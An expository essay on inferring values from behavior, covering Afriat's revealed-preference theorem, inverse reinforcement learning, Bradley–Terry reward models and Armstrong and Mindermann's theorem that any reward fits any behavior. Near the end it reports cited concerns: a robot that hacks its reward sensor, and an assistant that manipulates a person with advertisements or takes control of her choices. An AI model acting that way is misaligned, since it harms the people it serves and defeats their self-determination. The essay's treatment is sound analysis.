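# Economic rationalizability and the planner–reward no-free-lunch theorem: what choices can reveal about values

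## What it means to infer a reward from behavior

People's choices are evidence of what they value, and both economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to infer those values from the choices. Economists use purchases, journeys or career moves, mostly to predict how a new tax or train line will change behavior and who will be better off. AI researchers use recorded human actions, or people's judgments of which of two AI outputs is better, to estimate a goal for training a machine. Both fields have to assume something about how values lead to actions, because people make mistakes and an observer may be unable to tell a mistake from an unusual taste.

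Two theorems show how much inferring values from behavior depends on that assumption. Afriat's theorem (1967) gives the exact condition under which a list of purchases could have come from a shopper who maximizes some utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that if we assume nothing about how people turn values into actions, any behavior is compatible with any values.

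### Taste or mistake

A commuter leaves home at 8:00 every working day, walks twelve minutes to the station, misses the 8:10 train and waits for the 8:25. Why doesn't she leave at 7:55 and catch the earlier one?

Perhaps five more minutes at home are worth 3 to her, on some scale, and the earlier train is worth 2, so leaving at 8:00 is the right choice. Or perhaps the five minutes are worth only 1 and the train 2, but every morning she wrongly expects the walk to take nine minutes. She then thinks she can have both by leaving at 8:00, for a total of 3, and she keeps missing a train she would have liked to catch. She leaves at 8:00 in either case, so a camera over her front door would record the same thing.

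The numbers in this story are her *reward*, a function that scores outcomes or actions by how much she values them. Economists call it utility. Her *policy* is the rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every situation she might face. (Economists normally use "policy" for a government measure such as a tax rate.) What connects the two is the *planner*, the map from a person's reward to their policy. Armstrong and Mindermann put everything about how a person decides into the planner, so it holds good reasoning along with forgetfulness, short-sightedness and false beliefs about how long a walk takes. With $R$ for the reward, $p$ for the planner and $\pi$ for the policy,

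$$p(R) = \pi.$$

At least two planner–reward pairs explain the commuter's behavior. One combines a faultless planner with a reward that favors time at home, and the other combines an overoptimistic planner with a reward that favors the train. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner–reward pair *compatible* with the observed policy if it produces that policy. They assume the observer fully knows the policy and the environment, so more data would not resolve the ambiguity. The observer would still have to infer two unknowns, the planner and the reward, from one known policy.

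Economists and AI researchers both observe pieces of $\pi$, assume something about $p$, and solve for $R$. They differ mainly in what they want $R$ for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as an inference culture, which tries to understand the world. It describes reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains machines to maximize a reward by trial and error, as a control culture, which tries to act in the world.

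*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example of each. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data are almost no guide to what a cut would do. Economists used Danish car owners' behavior under the high tax to estimate what they want, then computed how they would behave under other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. In AI, researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved their measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

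### Rewards from demonstrations

Choosing a route takes many decisions, and each one changes the options for the next. Such problems are usually described as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. It also specifies a reward for each step and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. For the commuter on the platform at 8:12, the state might include the time, the weather and whether a bus is due. Armstrong and Mindermann start from a Markov decision process with the reward removed, which is roughly what someone watching her would know.

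Reinforcement learning takes the process and its reward and looks for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations, which are recorded human actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behavior. Assuming that the behavior is optimal fixes the planner in advance. Even so, they found a problem they called degeneracy, which is that any given policy is optimal for a large set of rewards. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all policies equally good.

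Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe inverse reinforcement learning as inverting a model of the demonstrator's planning algorithm. Every method needs such a model, and most no longer assume that the demonstrator plans perfectly. The common choice is a planner that takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, including future rewards, so it takes better actions more often. According to Rawat and Rust, economists and AI researchers reached this formula independently and interpret it differently. In the economists' version, people always choose the best action, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that they see. Some early work on inverse reinforcement learning treats the same randomness as error. If the commuter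 leaves at 7:55 one morning in ten, this could be explained by an early meeting that the observer did not know about under the first interpretation, and by a slip under the second. It is therefore easy to overlook that using the formula still leaves open whether the apparent randomness reflects tastes or mistakes.

Random noise is a poor explanation for an error that the commuter makes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that methods assuming noisy rationality go wrong when suboptimal actions are repeated. After two hundred departures at 8:00, such a method would assign a probability close to 1 to her preferring five minutes at home to the earlier train, and two hundred more departures would raise that probability further.

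Beliefs are one of several factors that can distort an estimated reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, lists what an analyst has to hold fixed before choices reveal payoffs: how the world changes in response to actions, which options people had, what they knew, and how the random part of their choices behaves. If the analyst leaves one of these out, its effect on choices can be mistaken for part of the reward. Suppose the commuter cannot leave before her babysitter arrives at 7:58. A method that wrongly lists 7:55 among her options will attribute her later departure to a preference for staying at home.

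### Rewards from comparisons

People can often recognize good behavior that they could not demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward that predicted these answers, called *comparison labels*, while a second network learned to act to earn that reward. People took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

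To get from labels to a reward, Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. For two items $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, it gives the probability that a person prefers $A$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The log odds of preferring $A$ equal its reward minus the other item's reward. If the rewards are equal, each item is preferred half the time. With a difference of 1, the item with the higher reward is preferred about 73 percent of the time, and with a difference of 3, about 95 percent. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an equivalent form in which each item has a positive "strength" and wins with probability equal to its share of the pair's total strength.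 The reward is the logarithm of the strength. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this remains the most common way to train a reward model.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread. Rawat points out a more serious restriction, which is that the labels determine differences only across the range of comparisons people made.

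In the shared equation, the Bradley–Terry model is a planner because it takes a reward and returns the probability of each label. Like the faultless commuter, it is an assumption about people. Christiano and colleagues had to alter it because, under the plain formula, a person almost never errs when one clip is far better than the other, whereas real raters make some errors however large the gap. They assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of any label between 5 and 95 percent.

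That correction covers careless errors but not things that raters fail to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates two reasons why raters might split evenly between two answers from an AI system. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much worse but have a flaw that takes more time or care to find than the raters gave it. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. The second case is more worrying for AI training, because a reward model should learn to give low scores to fluent answers with hidden errors. Like the commuter's departure time, a rater's label reflects both what the person values and what the person noticed.

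### Fit, uniqueness and use

In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) set out to use purchase data, without assuming a particular formula for utility, to test whether the data are consistent with utility maximization, recover the underlying preferences, and forecast demand. These tasks answer different questions about a reward, which discussions of reward learning often conflate.

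To *rationalize* choices is to find a reward that would lead a stated planner to make them. Sometimes no such reward exists. If a person always prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, no scores can make every choice the higher-scoring option. A planner that always picks the highest score is therefore *testable*, meaning that some possible data would contradict it. Passing the test is weak evidence that a person plans this way, since the commuter's choices fit a faultless planner even though she may not be one.

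**Does only one reward fit?** A reward is *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, up to changes that do not matter, such as adding a constant to every score. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward is often not identified, even with unlimited data. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ that turns the true reward $R^*$ into observations. Even a perfect learner can end up with any reward $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$, because more data of that kind could not distinguish $R'$ from $R^*$.

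An example from Rawat and Rust shows that a reward can fit behavior perfectly and still reveal little about what the person wants. It gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under the standard noisy planner, this reward reproduces the behavior exactly, whatever the person wants, because each action's score already includes the effect of its consequences. For the commuter, it would give "leave at 8:00" a high score without any term for trains.

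People usually want to infer a reward so that they can use it in new situations, which is called *counterfactual* use. A score attached to "leave at 8:00" would still favor 8:00 after the railway changed its timetable. Rawat and Rust make the same point about self-driving cars. If researchers infer a reward from city driving without separating what drivers want from how city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city but fail on country roads. They also cite a success, in which economists fitted a model only to the control group of a field experiment and it accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behavior.

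Some uses of an inferred reward do not require identifying it uniquely. Let $g(R)$ be what we want to compute from the reward $R$, such as a forecast or a recommended action. Skalse and colleagues' condition is that $g$ must be the same for any two rewards the data cannot distinguish. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) applies the same idea to statistical estimates. A quantity can be identified even when the reward cannot, provided that the quantity is the same for every reward consistent with the observed choice probabilities.

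The choice between the two accounts of the commuter matters for some uses and not for others. If the railway moves the 8:10 to 8:13, both accounts predict that she will still leave at 8:00 and will now catch the train, so a forecaster does not need to choose between them. If her phone starts to display the true walking time, the account on which she has been making a mistake predicts that she will start leaving at 7:55, while the other predicts that she will still leave at 8:00. The choice also matters to a digital assistant deciding whether to hurry her out at 7:55, which would raise her reward by one point if she has been making a mistake and lower it by one point if she has not. Accurate predictions of what she does on ordinary mornings cannot settle which is true, because both accounts make the same ones.

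### The order of work

Someone with demonstrations or comparison labels can take these problems in order, first testing whether any reward fits the data under the planner they intend to assume. If none does, either the planner is wrong or the data contain errors it doesn't account for, and estimating a reward anyway would hide the problem.

If one reward fits the behavior, many usually do, so the analyst needs an assumption that narrows them down. Economists often use an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that the reward stays the same when something else, such as prices or the environment, varies. When the planner is also uncertain, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the analyst also needs a *normative assumption* about what counts as a mistake or a plausible reward, and that observed behavior cannot supply this assumption. They note that people often agree about when someone else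 is being irrational, and conclude that people must already share such assumptions.

The assumption then needs separate evidence, which more choices of the same kind will not provide. One could ask the commuter how long she thinks the walk takes, or tell her how long it takes and see whether she leaves earlier. Economists developed much of their method for shoppers who face known prices and budgets. Demonstrations and comparison labels usually lack these, so one has to check case by case whether a technique still applies.

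Inferring a reward from behavior generally yields an *identified set*, which contains all the rewards that fit the data under the stated assumptions. The analyst should report that set along with the uses for which its members agree. Before anyone has asked the commuter about the walk, for example, the analyst could safely forecast her response to the new timetable but not set her alarm clock, because the rewards in the set agree only about the forecast.

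## Testing choices against an assumed model of rationality

Afriat's theorem concerns one particular planner, under which a person considers all the bundles of goods she can afford on each shopping trip and buys one with the highest utility. Her utility function doesn't change between trips or with prices. If some utility function fits her purchases, the theorem gives a way to construct one.

### Looking for cycles

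Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bananas, in any quantity, and we record two trips. Here are two versions of the record, with the same prices but the purchases swapped.

| Dataset and trip | Price per kilo (apples, bananas) | Kilos bought (apples, bananas) | Cost | What the other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | 6 | 9 |
| A, trip 2 | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 9 |
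| B, trip 1 | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| B, trip 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |

If a consumer buys one bundle when another would have cost no more, economists say the first is *revealed preferred* to the second. If the second would have cost less, the preference is strict. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids any series of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. A cycle made up entirely of exact ties in cost is allowed, because the consumer may like all the bundles equally.

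Dataset A passes because the money she spent on each trip would not have bought the other bundle, so her choices reveal no preference between the two. Dataset B fails because she chose the bundle with more apples on the first trip although the other cost 3 less, and the bundle with more bananas on the second although the other again cost 3 less, so each bundle would have to be better than the other.

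Checking purchases in pairs can miss an inconsistency. Suppose she can also buy cherries, and buys one kilo of fruit on each of three trips. She buys apples at 2 when bananas cost 1 and cherries 3, then bananas at 2 when cherries cost 1 and apples 3, and finally cherries at 2 when apples cost 1 and bananas 3. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but together they rank apples above bananas, bananas above cherries and cherries above apples. With only two goods, any data that violate GARP also contain a contradictory pair, according to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024). The experiment in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) used three goods to distinguish contradictory pairs from longer cycles that contain no such pair. A contradictory pair rules out any preference that can rank every two bundles, whereas a longer cycle without one rules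 out only those that are also transitive, meaning that whoever prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ also prefers $x$ to $z$.

For longer records, Varian proposed a procedure that *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) sets out in three steps. A computer lists every direct comparison, extends the list through chains of comparisons, and then checks whether any bundle at the bottom of a chain was bought when the bundle at the top would have cost less. The work grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so a thousand purchases take about a billion elementary operations, which a computer can do quickly. Two purchases can be enough to fail the test, so economists can test each person separately without assuming that people have similar tastes. The record has to be fairly complete, because if all the prices or all the quantities of one good are missing, they can always be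 filled in so that the data pass.

### From inequalities to a utility

It is easy to see that a maximizer satisfies GARP, since going around a forbidden cycle would give a bundle more utility than itself. Afriat proved the converse, which is that if there is no such cycle, some utility fits. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the following statements are equivalent:

1. Some *locally non-satiated* preference relation rationalizes the purchases. (Locally non-satiated means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is a better one.)
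2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. Each purchase $t$ has a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,
$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, \mathbf{p}^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

The third statement contains the *Afriat inequalities*. The bundle she bought on trip $t$ is $x^t$, and $\mathbf{p}^t$ is the list of prices on that trip (in bold because $p$ already stands for the planner). So $\mathbf{p}^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ is how much more $x^s$ would have cost than $x^t$ on trip $t$. We can read $u^t$ as the utility of her purchase and $\lambda^t$ as the utility of one more unit of money on that trip. Each inequality then limits the utility of another bundle. If that bundle would have cost 3 more than her purchase, its utility can be higher by at most $3\lambda^t$.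 If it would have cost 3 less, its utility must be lower by at least $3\lambda^t$.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, derives the inequalities for smooth, concave utility. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and at a bundle that maximizes utility within a budget, the tangent's slopes are proportional to the prices. The tangent at each purchased bundle therefore gives the right-hand side of the inequality.

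To go the other way, from the numbers to a utility, take the lowest of the tangents at every point:

$$U(x) = \min_t \left\{ u^t + \lambda^t\, \mathbf{p}^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right\}.$$

Anything she could have afforded on trip $t$ costs no more than $x^t$, so its value on that trip's tangent is at most $u^t$. The utility of $x^t$, the bundle she bought, is exactly $u^t$, because the Afriat inequalities keep all the other tangents at or above $u^t$ at that bundle. It is therefore one of the best bundles she could afford.

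In dataset A, each bundle would have cost 3 more than the other on the other's trip, so the inequalities are

$$u^2 \le u^1 + 3\lambda^1, \qquad u^1 \le u^2 + 3\lambda^2.$$

Setting both $u$'s to 0 and both $\lambda$'s to 1 satisfies them. With $a$ kilos of apples and $b$ of bananas, the formula gives

$$U(a,b) = \min(2a + b - 6,\; a + 2b - 6).$$

Both purchases score 0. On the first trip $2a+b$ could not exceed 6, and on the second $a+2b$ could not exceed 6, so nothing she could afford on either trip scores more than 0.

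In dataset B, each bundle would have cost 3 less, so the signs change:

$$u^2 \le u^1 - 3\lambda^1, \qquad u^1 \le u^2 - 3\lambda^2.$$

Adding the two and canceling the $u$'s leaves $0 \le -3(\lambda^1 + \lambda^2)$. That is impossible, because both $\lambda$'s are positive.

I leave out the long part of the proof, which shows that the numbers exist whenever there are no cycles. In practice, a standard linear-programming routine can search for them, with about $N^2$ inequalities in $2N$ unknowns for $N$ purchases. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) proves that whether a solution exists depends only on the signs of the cost differences, and that replacing these differences with suitable numbers of the same signs removes the $\lambda$'s. Dataset B would therefore still fail if she had overpaid by only a cent each time.

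The first statement implies the fourth. If any locally non-satiated preference fits the purchases, so does a utility function that has no jumps, always increases with more of a good, and is concave, which roughly means that extra amounts are worth less and less. A finite list of purchases from known budgets therefore cannot show that a shopper's utility lacks these properties.

### Why some nearby bundle must be better

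Without local non-satiation, no dataset could fail the test, because a utility of zero for every bundle fits any data, including dataset B. Ng and Russell's all-zero reward fits any behavior in the same way.

On the first trip in dataset B, buying the bundle $(1, 4)$ would have left the shopper with 3 unspent, so she could also have afforded any bundle close enough to it. Local non-satiation implies that she prefers at least one of these nearby bundles to $(1, 4)$. What she bought is at least as good as that nearby bundle, so she must strictly prefer her purchase to $(1, 4)$. If she didn't care about having more of anything, we could infer nothing from her not choosing the cheaper bundle.

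This argument depends on being able to buy slightly more. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two goods sold only in whole units. A shopper buys one unit of the first good at a price of 3 when the second costs 2, and later, with the prices reversed, buys one unit of the second. This violates GARP, but she could value both goods equally, because the 1 she would have saved each time by choosing the cheaper good could not have bought anything else. The argument works again if she can spend the change on something divisible, even something that does not appear in the data.

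### How many utilities fit

Dataset A does not show which bundle the shopper prefers. The utility above gives both the same score, but $\min(2a+b-6,\; a+2b-5)$ also fits her purchases and puts the apple-heavy bundle ahead by 1. Swapping the 5 and the 6 reverses the ranking. These utilities represent different tastes, whereas doubling a utility or applying any other increasing function to it leaves every choice among bundles the same.

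Varian showed how to find what all the utilities that fit the data have in common. An *indifference curve* joins bundles that a person likes equally. Bundles that cost less than 6 on the first trip are worse than $(1, 4)$, and bundles with more of both fruits are better. The curve through $(1, 4)$ can run anywhere between these two regions, and $(4, 1)$ lies in the gap. According to Crawford and De Rock, more observations can narrow such gaps, and the curve becomes unique in the limit where the data cover prices and quantities completely.

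The same reasoning can bound predictions of new choices. Suppose the shopper from dataset A now spends 5 when both fruits cost 1 per kilo. She could afford either of her old bundles. If she bought less than a kilo of apples, her new bundle would have cost less than 6 on the first trip, when she chose $(1, 4)$ instead. Choosing the new bundle over $(1, 4)$ now would complete a forbidden cycle. The second trip rules out more than 4 kilos in the same way. So if she keeps maximizing the same utility, she will buy between 1 and 4 kilos of apples, and every amount in that range is possible.

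A single fitted utility can hide this uncertainty. Dataset A also fits $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. If the price of apples rises to 3 while bananas cost 1, and she spends 6, this function predicts that she will buy half a kilo of apples, while the utility built from the Afriat inequalities predicts none. Krishnamurthy therefore prefers a set of utilities to a single best estimate, and treats Afriat's theorem as a method of inverse reinforcement learning. In his main application, an adversary's radar replaces the shopper, a drone's maneuvers replace prices, and the radar's responses replace purchases. The analyst first tests whether the radar is maximizing any utility, then uses the set of utilities that fit to predict what it will do next.

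### What a pass is worth

Even random choices may pass the test. Suppose someone chose a bundle at random on each trip in dataset A, with every point on each budget line equally likely. On the first trip she could buy at most 3 kilos of apples, and her bundle would be affordable on the second trip only if she bought at least 2, which has a one in three chance. The chance that her second bundle would have been affordable on the first trip is also one in three. Apart from exact ties, she fails only if both happen, which has a one in nine chance, so she would pass eight times in nine.

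Some budgets make failure impossible. If a raise lets her afford on the second trip everything she could afford on the first, with money to spare, then she could not have afforded her second purchase on the first trip, so no cycle can form. Failure can also be rare when there are many goods. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) gives conditions under which the share of possible choices that fail shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows.

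*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the comparison of real shoppers with random ones to Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines, and to Bronars, who in 1987 calculated how often such consumers would fail the tests. Crawford and De Rock also describe Selten's measure, which subtracts the share of possible choices that would pass from the share of observed cases that do. For dataset A this gives $1 - 8/9$, or about 0.11. That seems about right for two purchases that reveal no preference between them.

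Real data often fail the test, so economists usually score how close they come to passing. To compute the most common score, Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, they ignore a comparison unless the rejected bundle was cheaper by more than some fraction, find the smallest fraction that removes every violation, and subtract it from 1. Dataset B scores 2/3, because its contradiction disappears once we ignore savings of up to a third. A score of 1 normally means the data pass, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies Afriat's test to AI models, notes that data can score 1 and still violate GARP when two bundles cost exactly the same.

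Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, scored the consistency of 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers' choices, first in two years of meat and vegetable purchases and then in an experiment with 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two risky accounts. Only 15.5 percent were perfectly consistent in the supermarket and 28.2 percent in the experiment, but the average scores were high and almost equal, at 0.946 and 0.941. They then shuffled how each person had divided their spending across the different budgets, and counted someone as an approximate maximizer only if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real choices. By this standard, 77 percent qualified in the experiment but only 23 percent in the supermarket. A score near 1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how other ways of choosing would have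 scored on the same budgets. Customers' scores in the two settings were also essentially uncorrelated, which makes it doubtful that either measures a general ability to choose well.

Even a demanding test cannot show that a person was maximizing utility. Someone could produce dataset A by always spending two-thirds of her money on whichever fruit is cheaper, without ever comparing bundles. The economists Halevy and Mayraz note that, in general, consistent choosers behave as if maximizing utility, but equally as if following a decision rule. Chen and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people whose choices fit utility maximization often rely on such rules.

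Equating consistency with GARP with "perfect decision-making", as *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) does, is therefore too strong. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, exactly one of two equally likely events will happen. A ticket that pays 1 if the first happens costs 2, and a ticket that pays 1 if the second happens costs 1. Someone with 2 to spend buys one of the expensive tickets, which gives her an even chance of winning 1. She could have bought two of the cheap ones and had an even chance of winning 2. Her choice satisfies GARP because a single purchase cannot form a cycle with a strict step, so some increasing utility function fits it. To count it as a mistake, an economist has to assume that she cares only about how much she might win and how likely she is to win it. Her choice violates a stricter version of GARP that includes this assumption. But the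 purchase cannot show whether the assumption is true of her, since she might have a reason to want the money only if the first event happens.

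## What happens when the model of rationality is left open

In dataset B, the shopper bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, which Afriat's planner would not do under any utility. But she might have stable tastes and have mixed up the two price labels on both trips. Swapping the labels turns dataset B into dataset A, so every utility that fits A also fits B under a planner that maximizes utility but swaps the prices. To allow for such mistakes, an observer has to consider other planners. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if any planner is possible, an observer can learn nothing about a person's reward from their behavior.

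### Any reward fits any behavior

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the policy $\pi$ gives one action for each state, and the reward $R$ assigns a number between $-1$ and $1$ to each pair of state and action. A planner can be any function from rewards to policies. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. A state can contain the person's entire history, so the setting allows for memory and for behavior that looks random.

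**Theorem 1.** For every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

*Proof.* Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce $\pi$, some reward makes it do so, which is true by definition. Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial. The theorem depends on counting that constant function as a possible planner.

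Using probabilities instead of certainties doesn't avoid the problem. To update on behavior, an observer needs to know how likely the policy is under each reward, which is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

The probability of a behavior given a reward is undefined until the observer assigns a probability $P(p)$ to each planner. Suppose the commuter prefers either time at home or the earlier train, and leaves at either 7:55 or 8:00. There are four possible planners, since each of the two rewards can lead to either departure time. For each reward, two of the four planners make her leave at 8:00. If all four are equally likely, leaving at 8:00 has a probability of one half under both rewards, so the observer learns nothing about which reward she has by seeing her do it. To learn something, the observer must consider some planners more likely than others before seeing any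 behavior.

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong gives an example in which even the full program behind an agent's behavior does not determine the agent's reward. The agent keeps pressing the left button. If an outsider flips a switch, it presses the right button instead, and flipping the switch again returns it to the left. The same program fits three interpretations. Perhaps the agent wants to press the left button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the right button, and the switch frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys, and it is always doing what it wants.

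Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this ambiguity from a more familiar one, in which several rewards fit because the observer has seen the person in too few environments. Observing more environments can resolve the familiar ambiguity if the person acts optimally, but it doesn't resolve the one in Theorem 1, because the constant planner fits the policy however many environments the policy covers. Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that what *ought* to be can't be derived from what *is* without a further premise.

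The theorem does not make behavior harder to predict. An observer who only wants to know what the commuter will do tomorrow can use any compatible pair, or use the policy directly.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs that anyone can build from a policy without knowing anything else about the person. They call these pairs *degenerate*. Two of them use the *greedy* planner $p_g$, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward

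$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s) = a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which gives a point for doing in each state $s$ whatever the person does there. The negative of a planner, $-p$, treats each reward as $p$ would treat its opposite, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The negative of the greedy planner therefore takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

For the shopper, a state is a trip with its prices and budget, and an action is buying a bundle she can afford.

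| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the shopper in dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns $\pi$ for every reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and buys what she buys regardless |
| Greedy, $p_g$ | $R_\pi$ | She wants the apple-heavy bundle at the first prices and the banana-heavy one at the second, for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy, $-p_g$ | $-R_\pi$ | She wants anything except those two purchases, and always makes them |

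The same three pairs fit dataset A once we swap the bundles. Dataset B's violation of GARP makes no difference to them.

The greedy planner in the second pair never makes a mistake, yet it fits dataset B because $R_\pi$ can score the same bundle differently at different prices. The utility in Afriat's theorem has to score a bundle the same way on every trip. The planner that ignores rewards fits dataset B even with a fixed utility, such as one that counts only bananas.

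An assistant that shops for her would act very differently under the three rewards. With a reward of 0, it has no reason to buy one bundle over another. With $R_\pi$ it copies her, and with $-R_\pi$ it buys anything but what she would have bought. Copying her rules out doing better than she did. If the shopper misread the labels, one utility that fits her choices makes the two bundles equally good, so an assistant given this information could save her 3 on each trip, while an assistant with $R_\pi$ would repeat her mistake.

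### What the wrong reward can cost

An assistant's *regret* is how much less reward it earns for the person than the best possible policy would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that see a distorted version of their true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. If any distortion is possible, the robot cannot conclude that it should leave the shower and bake cakes, because the reading for cakes might be the false one. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly treat a person's behavior as a distorted version of the behavior that would be best for that person.

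The bound is that whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible for any policy and any reward. To prove it, choose the reward $R$ for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and suppose they earn $M$ and $m$. The assistant's policy earns some amount $V$ in between. If $R$ is the true reward, its regret is $M - V$. If the true reward is $-R$, every total changes sign. The best policy now earns $-m$ and the assistant earns $-V$, so its regret is $V - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, which is the worst regret possible, so at least one of them is half of that or more. (Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so they pair each reward $R$ with $1 - R$ instead.)

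Suppose an assistant has to buy either apples or bananas, and the shopper values one at 1 and the other at $-1$, but the assistant doesn't know which. Buying the wrong fruit gives the worst regret, which is 2. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1, half the worst case, whichever fruit the shopper prefers, and the bound implies that it can't guarantee less. If it instead trusts a degenerate reward and maximizes it, its regret can be the full 2.

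*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound for sets that don't include every conceivable reward, provided the rewards in them conflict enough. In its simplest example, the reward is for being in one of two states, but which one is unknown. No policy has a better worst case than alternating between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state is rewarded.

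This bound is for the worst case and doesn't indicate how likely that case is. An assistant that thinks it very unlikely that people want the opposite of what they choose can expect much less regret. But the person's behavior cannot support this belief about planners.

The ambiguity causes a further problem if the assistant can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows someone manipulative advertisements, sees her buy the product, and concludes that she really likes it. The advertisements may have given her a new taste, which she then satisfied rationally, or they may have left her tastes unchanged and made her act against them. Both explanations fit everything she does, whether or not she sees the advertisements.

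An assistant may decide to advertise even if it is 99 percent sure of the second account, that advertisements only mislead her. Suppose she earns a reward of 10 without an advertisement. With one, she earns 9.9 if her tastes are unchanged, but 40 if it has given her a new taste that is very easy to satisfy. The expected reward from advertising is $0.99 \times 9.9 + 0.01 \times 40$, or about 10.2, so the assistant advertises. It also chooses which taste to promote, so it can look for one that raises the expected reward above 10. If she often makes mistakes, the assistant has a simpler motive to take control of her choices, because doing so would get her more of what she already wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their formalism has no concept of self-determination that would count against this.

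### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the many theories that fit the same data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper argues that this principle does not rule out a planner that returns one fixed policy whatever the person wants, even though such a planner seems contrived.

They measure an object's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list the tosses.

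The measure depends on the programming language. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller imagines a computer that prints one particular record of a million coin tosses when its input is a single 0, and works normally on any input that follows a 1. On this computer the record has a complexity of one bit. For any two languages, complexities can differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, but we can choose languages that make this amount as large as we like. Someone could therefore design a language in which the sensible account of a person is one bit long and every other account is enormous.

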